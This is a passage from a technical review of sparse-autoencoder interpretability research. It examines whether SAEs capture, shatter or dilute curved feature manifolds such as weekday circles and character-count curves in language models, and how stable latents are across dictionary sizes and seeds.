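1. They took the test vectors in which the manifold was present, along with the manifold's true contribution $m^{(j)}$ to each vector $j$.
2. They picked $n$ decoder directions one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of the variance still left in those contributions.
3. They ran the SAE on the full vectors, set every activation outside the chosen group to zero and decoded the rest to get $\hat{m}^{(j)}$.
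4. They compared the result with the true contributions:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m^{(j)} - \hat{m}^{(j)}\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m^{(j)} - \bar{m}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the mean contribution. A circle spans two dimensions, so an SAE that captured it would score close to 1 with $n=2$. An SAE that tiled the circle would score much lower, even if its full reconstruction were perfect, because step 3 switches off most of the tiles.

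The score peaked near $k=4$ and was lower on either side, though the decline below the peak rests on a single setting, $k=3$. The SAE cannot have fully captured most of the manifolds at $k=4$, although Bhalla and colleagues call it a sweet spot for capture. Four active latents shared among four manifolds leave one for each, and one latent cannot locate a point in a plane. The manifolds span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four of them takes ten or eleven active latents. Because activations cannot be negative, even two latents leave at least a quarter of the variance of a centred circle unexplained. The peak is better read as the setting where a few latents come closest to describing a whole manifold.

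### Shattering, capture and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes that the SAEs passed through as $k$ increased. They call the clean partition from the theory section "shattering".

| Regime | Where it appeared | Latents per manifold | Firing pattern within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattering | Low $k$ | Many more than its subspace has dimensions | Latents mostly exclude one another |
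| Capture | Intermediate $k$ | About as many as its subspace has dimensions | All fire together |
| Dilution | High $k$ | Many more than its subspace has dimensions | Some pairs fire together, others exclude each other |

In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary for a wider audience, the same researchers place dilution between shattering and capture in terms of how much different points share latents. But in the experiment, dilution came last, at the highest values of $k$. A TopK SAE has to activate $k$ latents for every vector, so $k = 25$ leaves room for many redundant ones.

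The observed shattering did not fully match its definition, because at low $k$ latents also responded to unrelated manifolds. For example, a latent that covered a patch of a sphere might also cover part of a helix. The count of latents per manifold can also miss shattering, since it includes only latents that fire on at least 10% of the manifold's points. A manifold divided equally among twenty latents with no overlap would have a count of zero.

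The firing patterns still showed which latents belonged together. The researchers fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other after allowing for all the other latents. Grouping latents by these links largely recovered the known manifolds, and decoding each group reproduced its manifold's shape. The groups were clearest for $k$ between about 8 and 16, which includes the ten or eleven active latents needed for capture. A group of latents can therefore preserve the position on a manifold even when no single latent describes the whole manifold.

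The dictionary had 512 latents throughout, but it divided the manifolds differently as $k$ changed. The number of latents on a curve therefore depends on the sparsity setting as well as the dictionary size. For some encoders, it also depends on how much the intensity varies.

### Counting manifolds instead of latents

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) later tested whether SAEs fragment manifolds because SAEs count each active latent separately. Its benchmark used 128 manifolds, half straight and half curved, again in 128 dimensions. Together these manifolds span about 237 dimensions, so they have to overlap, as features in superposition do. The 48 manifolds in the earlier benchmark span at most 126 dimensions and could just fit without overlapping.

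The researchers compared a TopK SAE with block-sparse featurizers, which group their latents into small blocks and limit how many blocks can be active. An active block can use all its latents freely. Three versions of these featurizers explained 93% to 97% of a manifold's variance on average, with one block per manifold. The SAE explained about 53%, with as many latents as the manifold's subspace had dimensions. Its activations could be negative in this test, so the restriction to non-negative values doesn't account for its lower score.

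Fel and colleagues attribute tiling to the number of latents that an exact description requires. An SAE normally needs three active latents to place a point exactly in a three-dimensional subspace, but it can approximate the point with one latent that covers the surrounding region. When the limit on active latents is tight, the SAE can stay within it by learning many such latents and using one at a time. The experiment supports this account, because the same data yielded whole manifolds once the limit applied to blocks. However, the researchers generated the data from the same model of activations that block-sparse featurizers assume, which favours their method. The SAE's score also averages over straight and curved manifolds, so it doesn't measure how well the SAE captured the curved ones.

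An SAE can also fail to recover the known structure when the data contains no curves. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 training runs on a known dictionary of straight directions, which varied how often one feature occurred only alongside another. No run recovered the full dictionary, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect. An SAE spreading a variable over many partly redundant latents is therefore not good evidence on its own that the variable lies on a curve.

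### Differences from real activations

Bhalla and colleagues state that they do not claim neural networks fit their model. Their manifolds are equally common, equal in average size and independent of one another, and they sampled each manifold's coordinates uniformly. Text is much less even. For example, recent years probably come up more often than distant ones, so an SAE could lower its loss by giving recent years more latents. It would then split recent years more finely because they occur more often, even if the network represented all years with the same precision.

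Real variables may also occur together in ways that the artificial ones do not. If a month and a season nearly always appear together, an SAE might represent the pair with one active latent instead of two, as in Till's argument about combinations. That latent would cover part of both curves. Experiments with independent manifolds cannot show how often this happens, or whether a real curve is more like the fixed-length circle that SAEs tiled or the ring that they did not.

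## Latent families in trained language models

Researchers don't know in advance which curves exist in a trained language model or which latents describe them. They can look for groups of related latents in a dictionary, or choose a variable such as temperature and look for latents that respond to it. The best-documented cases are weekdays and months in two open models, years and several other variables in Llama 3.1 8B, and character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

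### Finding the weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues started from the dictionary. They reasoned that an SAE would describe a circle with several latents whose decoder directions are similar, so groups of similar directions might reveal circles that nobody had thought to look for. They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and on Mistral 7B, a larger open model, in three steps:

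1. Group the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. For each group, set every other latent to zero and decode, which leaves only the part of each activation vector that the group describes.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plot the results along those directions to look for shapes.

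On artificial data containing two circles in separate planes, these steps recovered both circles almost exactly.

For GPT-2, the researchers sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups. Three groups formed circles in calendar order, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. For layer 8 of Mistral, they trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents and obtained about 2,700 groups. They inspected roughly 2,000 of these and found circles for the days and the months, but no other clear examples.

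Five circles in about 2,500 groups is a low yield, and Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them. In Mistral, the method may have missed some circles because it linked two latents only if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.5 (an angle of at most 60°). Four evenly spaced latents on a circle centred on the origin are at least 90° apart, so they would have ended up in separate groups.

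The weekday and month circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which also set the circle's radius, so the full shape resembles a cone. Real weekday vectors therefore vary in length, like the artificial ring that SAEs did not tile. A cone is easier to tile than that ring, however. Write a point on the cone as $s(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, h)$, where $s$ is the intensity, $\theta$ is the position around the circle and $h$ is a constant. A latent with weights $(a\cos\theta_0, a\sin\theta_0, -t)$ and an offset of zero receives the input

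$$s\,[\,a\cos(\theta-\theta_0) - th\,].$$

The sign of this input doesn't depend on $s$, so the latent is active on the same arc at every intensity. A larger $t$ makes the arc narrower. A ReLU SAE can therefore tile a curve whose points share a common direction, even when intensity varies. On the artificial ring, $h$ is zero, so $t$ has no effect.

### What the irreducibility test measures

A group of latents can look like a circle on a plot and still consist of simpler features that happen to appear together. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions:

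- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of two sets of points that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. Dog breeds might be an example, if each breed has its own direction and only one is present at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift does either. Real data rarely fit such conditions exactly, so the researchers replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

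$$S(f) = \min I(a;b).$$

Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, so a value near zero means that the feature splits into independent parts. The mixture index is

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big).$$

In two dimensions, $M$ is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow band around a straight line. The researchers set $\varepsilon$, which controls the width of the band, to 0.1. A high $S$ and a low $M$ suggest an irreducible feature.

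The researchers scored all 1,000 GPT-2 groups on both indices and ranked them by $S(1-M)$. The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The researchers had already picked out these groups by eye, so the ranking is a check on their choice, not an independent discovery. But it does show that few groups in the dictionary look as irreducible as these.

The scores are less informative about continuity. The weekday group had a mixture index of 0.475 in its clearest plane. By the same formula, an evenly covered circle would score about 0.22. Seven equally common points would score about 0.29, because the band can cover two of them. The measured value is higher than both, perhaps because some days and intensities are more common than others, so it isn't evidence for one shape over the other.

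The strict definition treats seven exact points differently from a continuous circle. A straight line through two of the seven points contains two-sevenths of the data and has fewer dimensions than the plane, so the points count as a mixture and are reducible. A line crosses a continuous circle at no more than two points, which have zero probability, so the circle is not reducible in this way. Whether the weekday feature is strictly irreducible therefore depends on whether any data lies between the points for the seven days.

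### Between one day and the next

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the day names sit in clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To test whether Mistral can represent times between these clusters, they wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and a second set with "morning" and "evening". They projected the phrases' activation vectors onto the plane that best separates the plain day names. The early versions of each day generally moved towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next, as expected if the circle represents continuous time.

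This is suggestive, but the vectors came from layer 30 of a 32-layer model, whereas the dictionary that revealed the circle describes layer 8. It is also hard to tell from the plot whether a vector represents an intermediate time or a blend of two days. A vector that averaged "Monday" and "Tuesday" would appear only slightly inside the circle, because the midpoint between neighbouring corners of a heptagon is 90% as far from the centre as the corners are. The researchers relied on the plots and did not measure this difference.

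In layer 8, the word "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday in the Mistral weekday group, and "winter" falls between December and January in the month group. This is some evidence that the network uses positions between those of the named days and months, although "weekend" could again be a blend of its two days. Gupta and colleagues' view that the days are seven discrete states fits the day names better than it fits these cases.

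Even if the weekday circle is continuous, it is a poor test of whether an SAE divides a circle arbitrarily. Text refers to days mostly by seven names, so most of the vectors lie near seven points, and an SAE does well by giving each point a latent. Different dictionaries could then divide the circle the same way because of the vocabulary, whatever the shape of the underlying representation. Hue has no seven dominant values, so finding the same weekday latents across dictionaries would not show that hue latents should recur too.

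### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues started with nine variables, including age, colour, year, day of the week and sentence length. For each variable, they wrote a set of prompts in which mainly that variable changes, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with 150 different temperatures. They recorded the activation vector at the last token from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. PCA plots showed smooth, ordered shapes for many of the variables. Colours, for example, formed a bowl, with hue changing around it.

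The study used five types of SAE, trained on 500 million tokens of text with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each. Four were JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU with an L1 penalty. The fifth, Matryoshka, trains a series of nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones have to reconstruct the activations on their own. The main analysis used SAEs that explained more than about 85% of the variance in the activations.

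The researchers then repeated the capture test they had used on artificial data. Averaged over the manifolds and SAE types, the score kept rising until the group had many more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. The requirement that activations be non-negative cannot explain this excess, since it need only add one latent to the number of dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime. To put a number on the firing pattern within a group $G$, they average the signs of its Ising links $J_{ab}$ over all pairs of latents:

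$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\mathrm{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

Capture gives a $\rho$ near 1, shattering a $\rho$ near $-1$ and dilution a $\rho$ near zero.

The capture test is less exact here than on artificial data, where the researchers knew each manifold's true contribution to every vector. In Llama they had to infer it from differences between prompts, which can reflect things other than the manifold. For instance, the weekday prompts had the form "It's {time} on {day}", so the time of day varied too, and some of the extra latents may describe that variation. An average over manifolds also cannot show whether a few of them came close to capture.

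The same study casts doubt on grouping latents by decoder direction. Bhalla and colleagues took the three latents most relevant to each of colour, weekday and temperature, and compared five measures of which latents belong together. Ising links and the probability of firing together separated the three groups most clearly, while the similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. The test covered only nine latents, but the result suggests another reason why the search in GPT-2 and Mistral found so few circles. When the researchers grouped a whole dictionary by Ising links, they recovered the families for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for, which tracked the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

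### Days, digits and decades

Bhalla and colleagues mapped how SAEs divided the weekday manifold by sampling points in the three-dimensional space around it and recording which latent responded most strongly to each. Every SAE type had latents that responded mainly to particular days, but TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while L1 SAEs divided it with straight borders, as the work of Hindupur and colleagues on encoders would suggest. The day names thus seem to determine roughly where the latents lie, and the encoder determines the shape of the borders. Few real vectors lie near the borders, so moving the borders would change the loss very little.

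The years divided differently, with most of the SAEs having latents that responded to the final digit. A single latent might fire for 1917, 1927, 1937 and so on. Other latents carried information about the decade. A latent for the final digit tracks a second variable with natural boundaries of its own, rather than one stretch of a timeline.

The tokenizer may explain this. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the model probably receives 1987 as "198" followed by "7". The prompts ended with the year, so the recorded vectors probably belonged to the final digit's token. A latent for years ending in 7 might then respond to the token "7" wherever it completes a number. Testing the same latents on prices or page numbers would show whether they are specific to years. As with the base64 latents, the split may follow a real difference in the input that has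 little to do with the variable the researchers meant to study.

### Ten latents for 150 character counts

Character counts avoid both difficulties. No set of words names particular counts, and the count does not appear as digits in the text, so the model has to work it out from the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues first published their study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They took prose without line breaks and wrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku inferred each width from the text, and by the third line it predicted the line breaks with high probability.

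The researchers averaged the activation of every latent in a 10-million-latent crosscoder at each character count to find those that track the count. Ten latents had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each latent's activation rises and falls over a limited range of counts, and the ranges overlap so that two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time. Selecting for smooth curves favours latents that each cover a limited range, so it could have missed latents that follow the count less regularly. The ten still reconstruct most of the representation.

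Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activation vectors at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. They then rebuilt the vectors from the ten latents alone and averaged them in the same way. The rebuilt curve followed the original closely, with slight kinks near the ten decoder directions, like a smooth curve drawn with short, nearly straight segments.

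The original curve is smoother than the rebuilt one, which suggests that the network's representation is more continuous than the crosscoder's description of it. If the network had only ten discrete states and sometimes entered a neighbouring one by mistake, the average at each count would be a blend of neighbouring states. If errors rarely reached beyond the nearest neighbour, these averages would lie on straight lines between the states, and the original curve would have kinks at least as sharp as those in the rebuilt one. Larger errors could blur the kinks, however, so the smoothness does not rule out discrete states.

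Sparsity favors tiling this curve because only two or three of the ten latents are active at a time. Capturing its six dimensions without tiling would take at least six latents, most of them active at almost every count. Ten latents are also a very small share of a 10-million-latent dictionary, even though the model needs the count at every token of wrapped text. This is hard to reconcile with runaway tiling, in which a common manifold would absorb a large part of the dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues also observed splitting by line width, which adds some latents to the total, and they report similar families in dictionaries of other sizes.

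### Unequal widths and limited precision

The latents cover wider ranges as the character count increases. Equal ranges would be best if the data covered the arc evenly and each extra character moved the vector by the same amount, so at least one of these conditions must fail here. High counts are less common because only wide documents reach them, and this alone could lead an SAE to represent them more coarsely.

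The researchers also trained 150 probes, simple classifiers that each detect one count directly from the activation vectors. The probes also responded more broadly at high counts, even though they do not use a dictionary. At least some of the widening therefore probably comes from the network's own representation, in which 20 and 25 characters seem easier to tell apart than 120 and 125. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with how animals perceive numbers. If the comparison is right, the sizes of the pieces reflect a real property of the curve, even if the exact boundaries do not.

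The probes' typical error was about 5 characters. A single linear readout did about as well, explaining 98.5% of the variance in the count, which corresponds to an error of 4 or 5 characters, depending on how common the different counts are. The vectors need not lie along a straight line for this to work, because a curve can twist through six dimensions while still advancing steadily in one direction. The error does limit how small the pieces could be and still be meaningful. A boundary between 43 and 44 characters would mean little if the two counts often can't be told apart from the vectors.

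### Why a count becomes a curve

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line, the simplest way to represent a number, would work badly for the network. To keep 150 counts far enough apart to distinguish them despite noise, the vectors for high counts would have to be very long. The model also rescales its vectors between steps, which removes much of the information carried by length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve this but take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise that keeps the vectors similar in length while separating counts that are far apart.

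Because of this compromise, vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those somewhat further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further still become similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The number of characters left in the line, another variable in Haiku, also fits this account. It covers a smaller range at the precision the model needs, and two dimensions held 92% of its variance.

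Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a more general explanation in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They argue that the similarity between two vectors can reflect how closely related the corresponding values are, so a variable whose values change gradually produces a continuous curve. Their examples include colours, dates and years. When Gurnee and colleagues ran their simulation in three dimensions, the points formed a shape like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the curves in those examples.

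Both explanations describe pressures on the language model that would produce a curve whether or not anyone trained an SAE on it, and neither implies that the curve has ten parts.

### Reproductions in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers cannot repeat the study on the same model. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Sinii (2026) promises results contrary to Anthropic's in an earlier attempt, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, but the paper has placeholder text where the findings should be, so it is not evidence for or against the original study.

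T-Tech confirmed the main observations. In the stronger models, the average vectors formed smooth curves ordered by character count. Public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B contained latents with hill-shaped tuning curves; one Llama latent, for example, peaks near 62 characters. The 20 latents that varied most with the count had peaks spread over almost the whole line. In these two models, the decoder directions of the selected latents spanned nearly all of the average curve. This is a weaker check than the one on Haiku, which rebuilt the curve from the latents' activations, because directions can span a curve even if the activations do not follow it. Automatic descriptions of the latents often did not mention their connection with position.

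Other details differed:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Layer studied or best layer for reading the count | Layers 1 and 2 | Layers 3 to 18, never the first two |
| Variance in the count explained by a linear readout | 98.5% | 36% (GPT-2) to 87% (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Dimensions holding most of the curve | Six, with 95% of the variance | Three, with 94% to 98% (79% in GPT-2) |

The lower accuracy might explain the lower dimension. If counts were spread evenly over a 150-character line, the best readout, from Gemma 2 9B, would have an error of about 16 characters, roughly three times Haiku's. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a network that needs less precision can use less curvature, and so fewer dimensions.

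The experimental design might also explain some of the differences. Because every document had the same line width, the number of characters so far almost completely determined the number remaining, so a curve ordered by one is also ordered by the other. A model has to compute the number remaining from the count and the width, so it could represent that number in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width, so they could separate the two quantities.

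T-Tech also found that the curve makes about one turn over a line in the first two principal components, with a fitted period of about 155 for the stronger models. This may be an effect of PCA rather than evidence that the models count in a circle. PCA often turns a gradually changing sequence of vectors into waves whose periods depend on the sequence's length, and every sequence here was 150 positions long.

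### A readable curve may go unused

These observations show that activation vectors contain a variable in a particular arrangement, but not that later layers use that arrangement. In Pythia-160m, a linear readout of the count explained 74% of the variance, yet the model placed only 36% of line breaks correctly. In Gemma 3 4B, the readout explained only 49%, while the Gemma 3 models T-Tech tested placed at least 64% of line breaks correctly. The readout measures how easily a researcher can extract the count, and the network may extract it differently or barely use it.

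GPT-2 arranges the days of the week and the months in clear circles, but it did only about as well as random guessing when Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. It answered 8 of 49 questions correctly for days and 10 of 144 for months, while guessing would give about 7 and 12. The circles may help GPT-2 with something else, such as predicting ordinary text about dates, but their shape alone does not show what. Engels and colleagues therefore describe their irreducibility tests as purely statistical. They also cite earlier work by Hanna and colleagues, who found that GPT-2's representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape, and that the model's behaviour did not depend on it.

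## Comparisons across dictionary sizes and training runs

If an SAE divides a curve arbitrarily, a second SAE trained on the same activity should divide it differently. Researchers have compared SAEs that differ in dictionary size, in type or in random seed, which determines the starting weights. The division could be arbitrary in the number of latents on the curve, the positions of the boundaries between them, or the variables the latents respond to, and a finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

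### Three dictionaries for the character count

The strongest evidence that dictionaries do not divide a manifold arbitrarily comes from character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues compared the character-count latents in three dictionaries of different sizes and found very similar receptive fields, including the gradual widening at higher counts. They call this division of the curve "in some sense canonical" and conclude that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues warned of does not happen here.

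The evidence for the match is visual, consisting of one plot of the tuning curves from all three dictionaries and another of the cosine similarities between their decoder directions. The researchers describe the directions as "fairly consistent" across dictionaries, with the same pattern of similarity between near and distant latents. They do not give a summary number, such as the average distance between matching peaks.

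The text also doesn't give the sizes of the three dictionaries, which affect how strong the evidence from their similar ranges is. In the allocation model from the theory section, the number of latents on a given curve grows as $N^{\gamma}$, where $N$ is the dictionary size. For a smooth curve with $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma$ is 0.5. If one dictionary had ten latents on the curve, a dictionary twice as large would have about 14, and one ten times as large would have about 32. Similar ranges would therefore be strong evidence against continued splitting if the sizes differed tenfold, but much weaker evidence if they differed twofold.

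### The start of the line as an anchor

Gurnee and colleagues hypothesize that the start of the line, where the curve has an endpoint, naturally anchors the tiling. The first latent has to cover the lowest counts, and each later one has to cover the counts where the previous one's activation fades.

This could explain the positions of the latents, but not their number. Twenty latents anchored at zero would have different boundaries from ten. If the ranges stay the same as the dictionary grows, something else must keep their number from growing. Perhaps additional latents lower the loss more when they describe something other than position on the curve.

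The hypothesis also implies that an evenly filled closed circle should have no fixed tiling, because it has no end to serve as an anchor. SAEs trained on the circle from different seeds should place their latents at different angles, while SAEs trained on an arc should place them at similar positions. Researchers could test this with little compute by training a few dozen small SAEs on each shape and comparing the peaks of their tuning curves. The weekday circle would not be a fair test, because the seven day names could fix the latents' positions without an anchor.

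### One range, several line widths

Gurnee and colleagues found another kind of splitting. Three latents were active over about the same range, roughly 20 to 45 characters, but responded differently to line width. One was active at every width, another was more active in documents with long lines, and the third was more active on lines close to their limit.

At 40 characters, the latent that responds most strongly when a line is near its limit should be more active in a document that breaks lines at 45 characters than in one that breaks them at 120. A plot of the three latents' activations against character count alone would not show this difference. It would show three overlapping peaks, and a researcher might mistake the latents for redundant copies.

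It is unclear whether the network represents these combinations as units. Predicting a line break requires comparing the count with the width, and Haiku has a representation of the number of characters remaining. A crosscoder reads several layers at once, so one latent might combine the early count with the later estimate of characters remaining. But Till's argument about sparsity applies here too, so the crosscoder may have combined count and width even if the network represents them separately.

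The word "canonical" therefore fits the ranges better than it fits the latents. The ranges stayed similar across dictionary sizes, but several latents can share a range, and the number that do may well depend on the dictionary.

### New information or finer pieces

Character count is only one variable in one model. Leask and colleagues compared whole dictionaries of different sizes, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They asked whether the latents in a larger SAE add information that a smaller one lacks or only describe the same information differently.

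Their method, called stitching, inserts a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is "novel", because it supplies something that was missing. If the error rises, it is a "reconstruction latent", because the smaller SAE already described that part of the vector and the stitched SAE now adds it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so in GPT-2 they classed a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

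Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The remaining 879 resembled latents among the 768 in the smaller SAE. So at this step, most of the added capacity went to new information and only a little to describing old information with more latents. But these dictionaries are tiny by current standards, and the balance could change at larger sizes.

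The researchers also connected each reconstruction latent to all the similar latents in the smaller SAE, then swapped each connected group as a whole. Some groups showed ordinary splitting, with one latent becoming two. In others, a latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues mainly interpret such latents as compounds. In their illustration, a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a large SAE has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

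The same pattern could arise on a curve without any compounds. If a small SAE has latents centred at 40 and 60 characters and a larger one adds a latent at 50, the new latent will resemble both neighbours. Leask and colleagues allow for this by describing such latents as an "interpolation or composition" of the smaller SAE's latents, but their measurements do not distinguish the two.

### Taking latents apart

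Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE, to find out whether latents are made of simpler parts. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

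When the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the matching latent from five candidates, it was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

The decomposition of the Einstein latent suggests that it combines several concepts that can occur separately. A similar decomposition would be weaker evidence of this for a latent on a curve. The decoder directions of twenty-four latents on a circle are also twenty-four points on a circle, so a meta-SAE would tile them as an ordinary SAE tiles the original vectors. It might decompose the latent for a count of 50 characters into parts centred at 40 and 60, although a count of 50 is not a combination of those two counts. A successful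 decomposition can therefore show that a latent is not the smallest unit without showing that its parts are more fundamental.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. Their evidence mostly concerns discrete concepts and their combinations. It gives reason to expect that the variables latents respond to will change with dictionary size. For example, latents might respond to count alone at one size and to count together with line width at another. The evidence doesn't show that the boundaries along a curve move.

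### When a narrow latent takes over

A latent's apparent meaning can also depend on the rest of the dictionary because of absorption, Chanin and colleagues' term for when a narrow latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". An SAE could activate both on "lion", or only the "lion" latent if its decoder direction already includes the direction for starting with L. Activating only one lowers the sparsity penalty without harming the reconstruction. The general latent then responds to words that start with L, except "lion".

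Absorption arises in hierarchies, where one concept is a special case of another. Neighbouring ranges on a curve, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, are not related in this way, but a latent for a range can still fail to fire on particular cases covered by a more specific latent. Gurnee and colleagues found latents in Haiku that respond to short, medium and long tokens, but none of them fired on some common tokens. The researchers suspect that latents for those individual tokens had partly absorbed the information about length. If so, the gaps in a length latent's receptive field depend on which tokens have their own latents, and a larger dictionary will probably have more such latents.

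Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, are an attempt to prevent this. Their nested dictionaries might be the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Apart from any sparsity term, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. Suppose the latent for words that start with L is among the first 1,000 and the latent for "lion" is not. If the general latent stays silent on "lion", the smallest dictionary makes an error, because it has no "lion" latent to compensate.

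On a curve, Matryoshka SAEs should preserve a few broad latents while later ones add detail. The number of broad latents would still depend on the nested dictionary sizes, which the researcher chooses. Nesting also wouldn't determine the latents' positions on an evenly covered circle, where they could still rotate together. Matryoshka SAEs address the loss of general concepts more directly than the arbitrary placement of boundaries between latents.

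### Changing only the random seed

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes mixes the effect of size with the effect of initialization, because a larger dictionary also starts from different weights. Paulo and Belrose isolated the effect of initialization by training SAEs on identical data in identical order and changing only the seed. Their main SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the output of one component of Pythia 160M, a small open model.

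"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" paired each latent in one SAE with a unique partner in another, using an algorithm that maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. It counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions both gave the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on a Pythia model shared only 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

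Agreement fell as the dictionaries grew. This fits poorly with Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that ever larger dictionaries approach one set of true features, which suggests that agreement should rise. Some latents that appeared in only one SAE were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A latent can therefore track something real in the text even if another training run doesn't produce it.

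Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement. Absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active latents, whereas agreement between seeds improves in both cases. Like Bhalla and colleagues, they suggest that different seeds may lead to different descriptions of the same curve.

### Unstable latents in stable regions

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is well above the figure for Pythia, but the model, dictionary size and matching rule differ, and the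 GPT-2 rule ignores the encoder.

Individual latents varied widely around this average. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Most of the stability disappeared when the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the training method does not automatically produce agreement between seeds.

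Removing a random set of unstable latents damaged the reconstruction less than removing a set of stable latents a quarter of the size. The unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The character-count latents do not fit this profile well, since the count matters at every token of wrapped text. The general rate of disagreement between seeds is therefore a poor guide to how stable those latents would be.

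Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable latents rarely recurred across seeds, but the subspace they spanned did. The main directions of this subspace in one SAE described another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. They conclude that different seeds often produce different sets of directions within the same region of activation space. For a curve, this would mean that SAEs recover the same curve but divide it into different pieces. However, the region has an effective dimension in the hundreds, roughly 60% of the dimension of the whole space. It could contain many curves, but the result does not show that any particular curve has unstable pieces.

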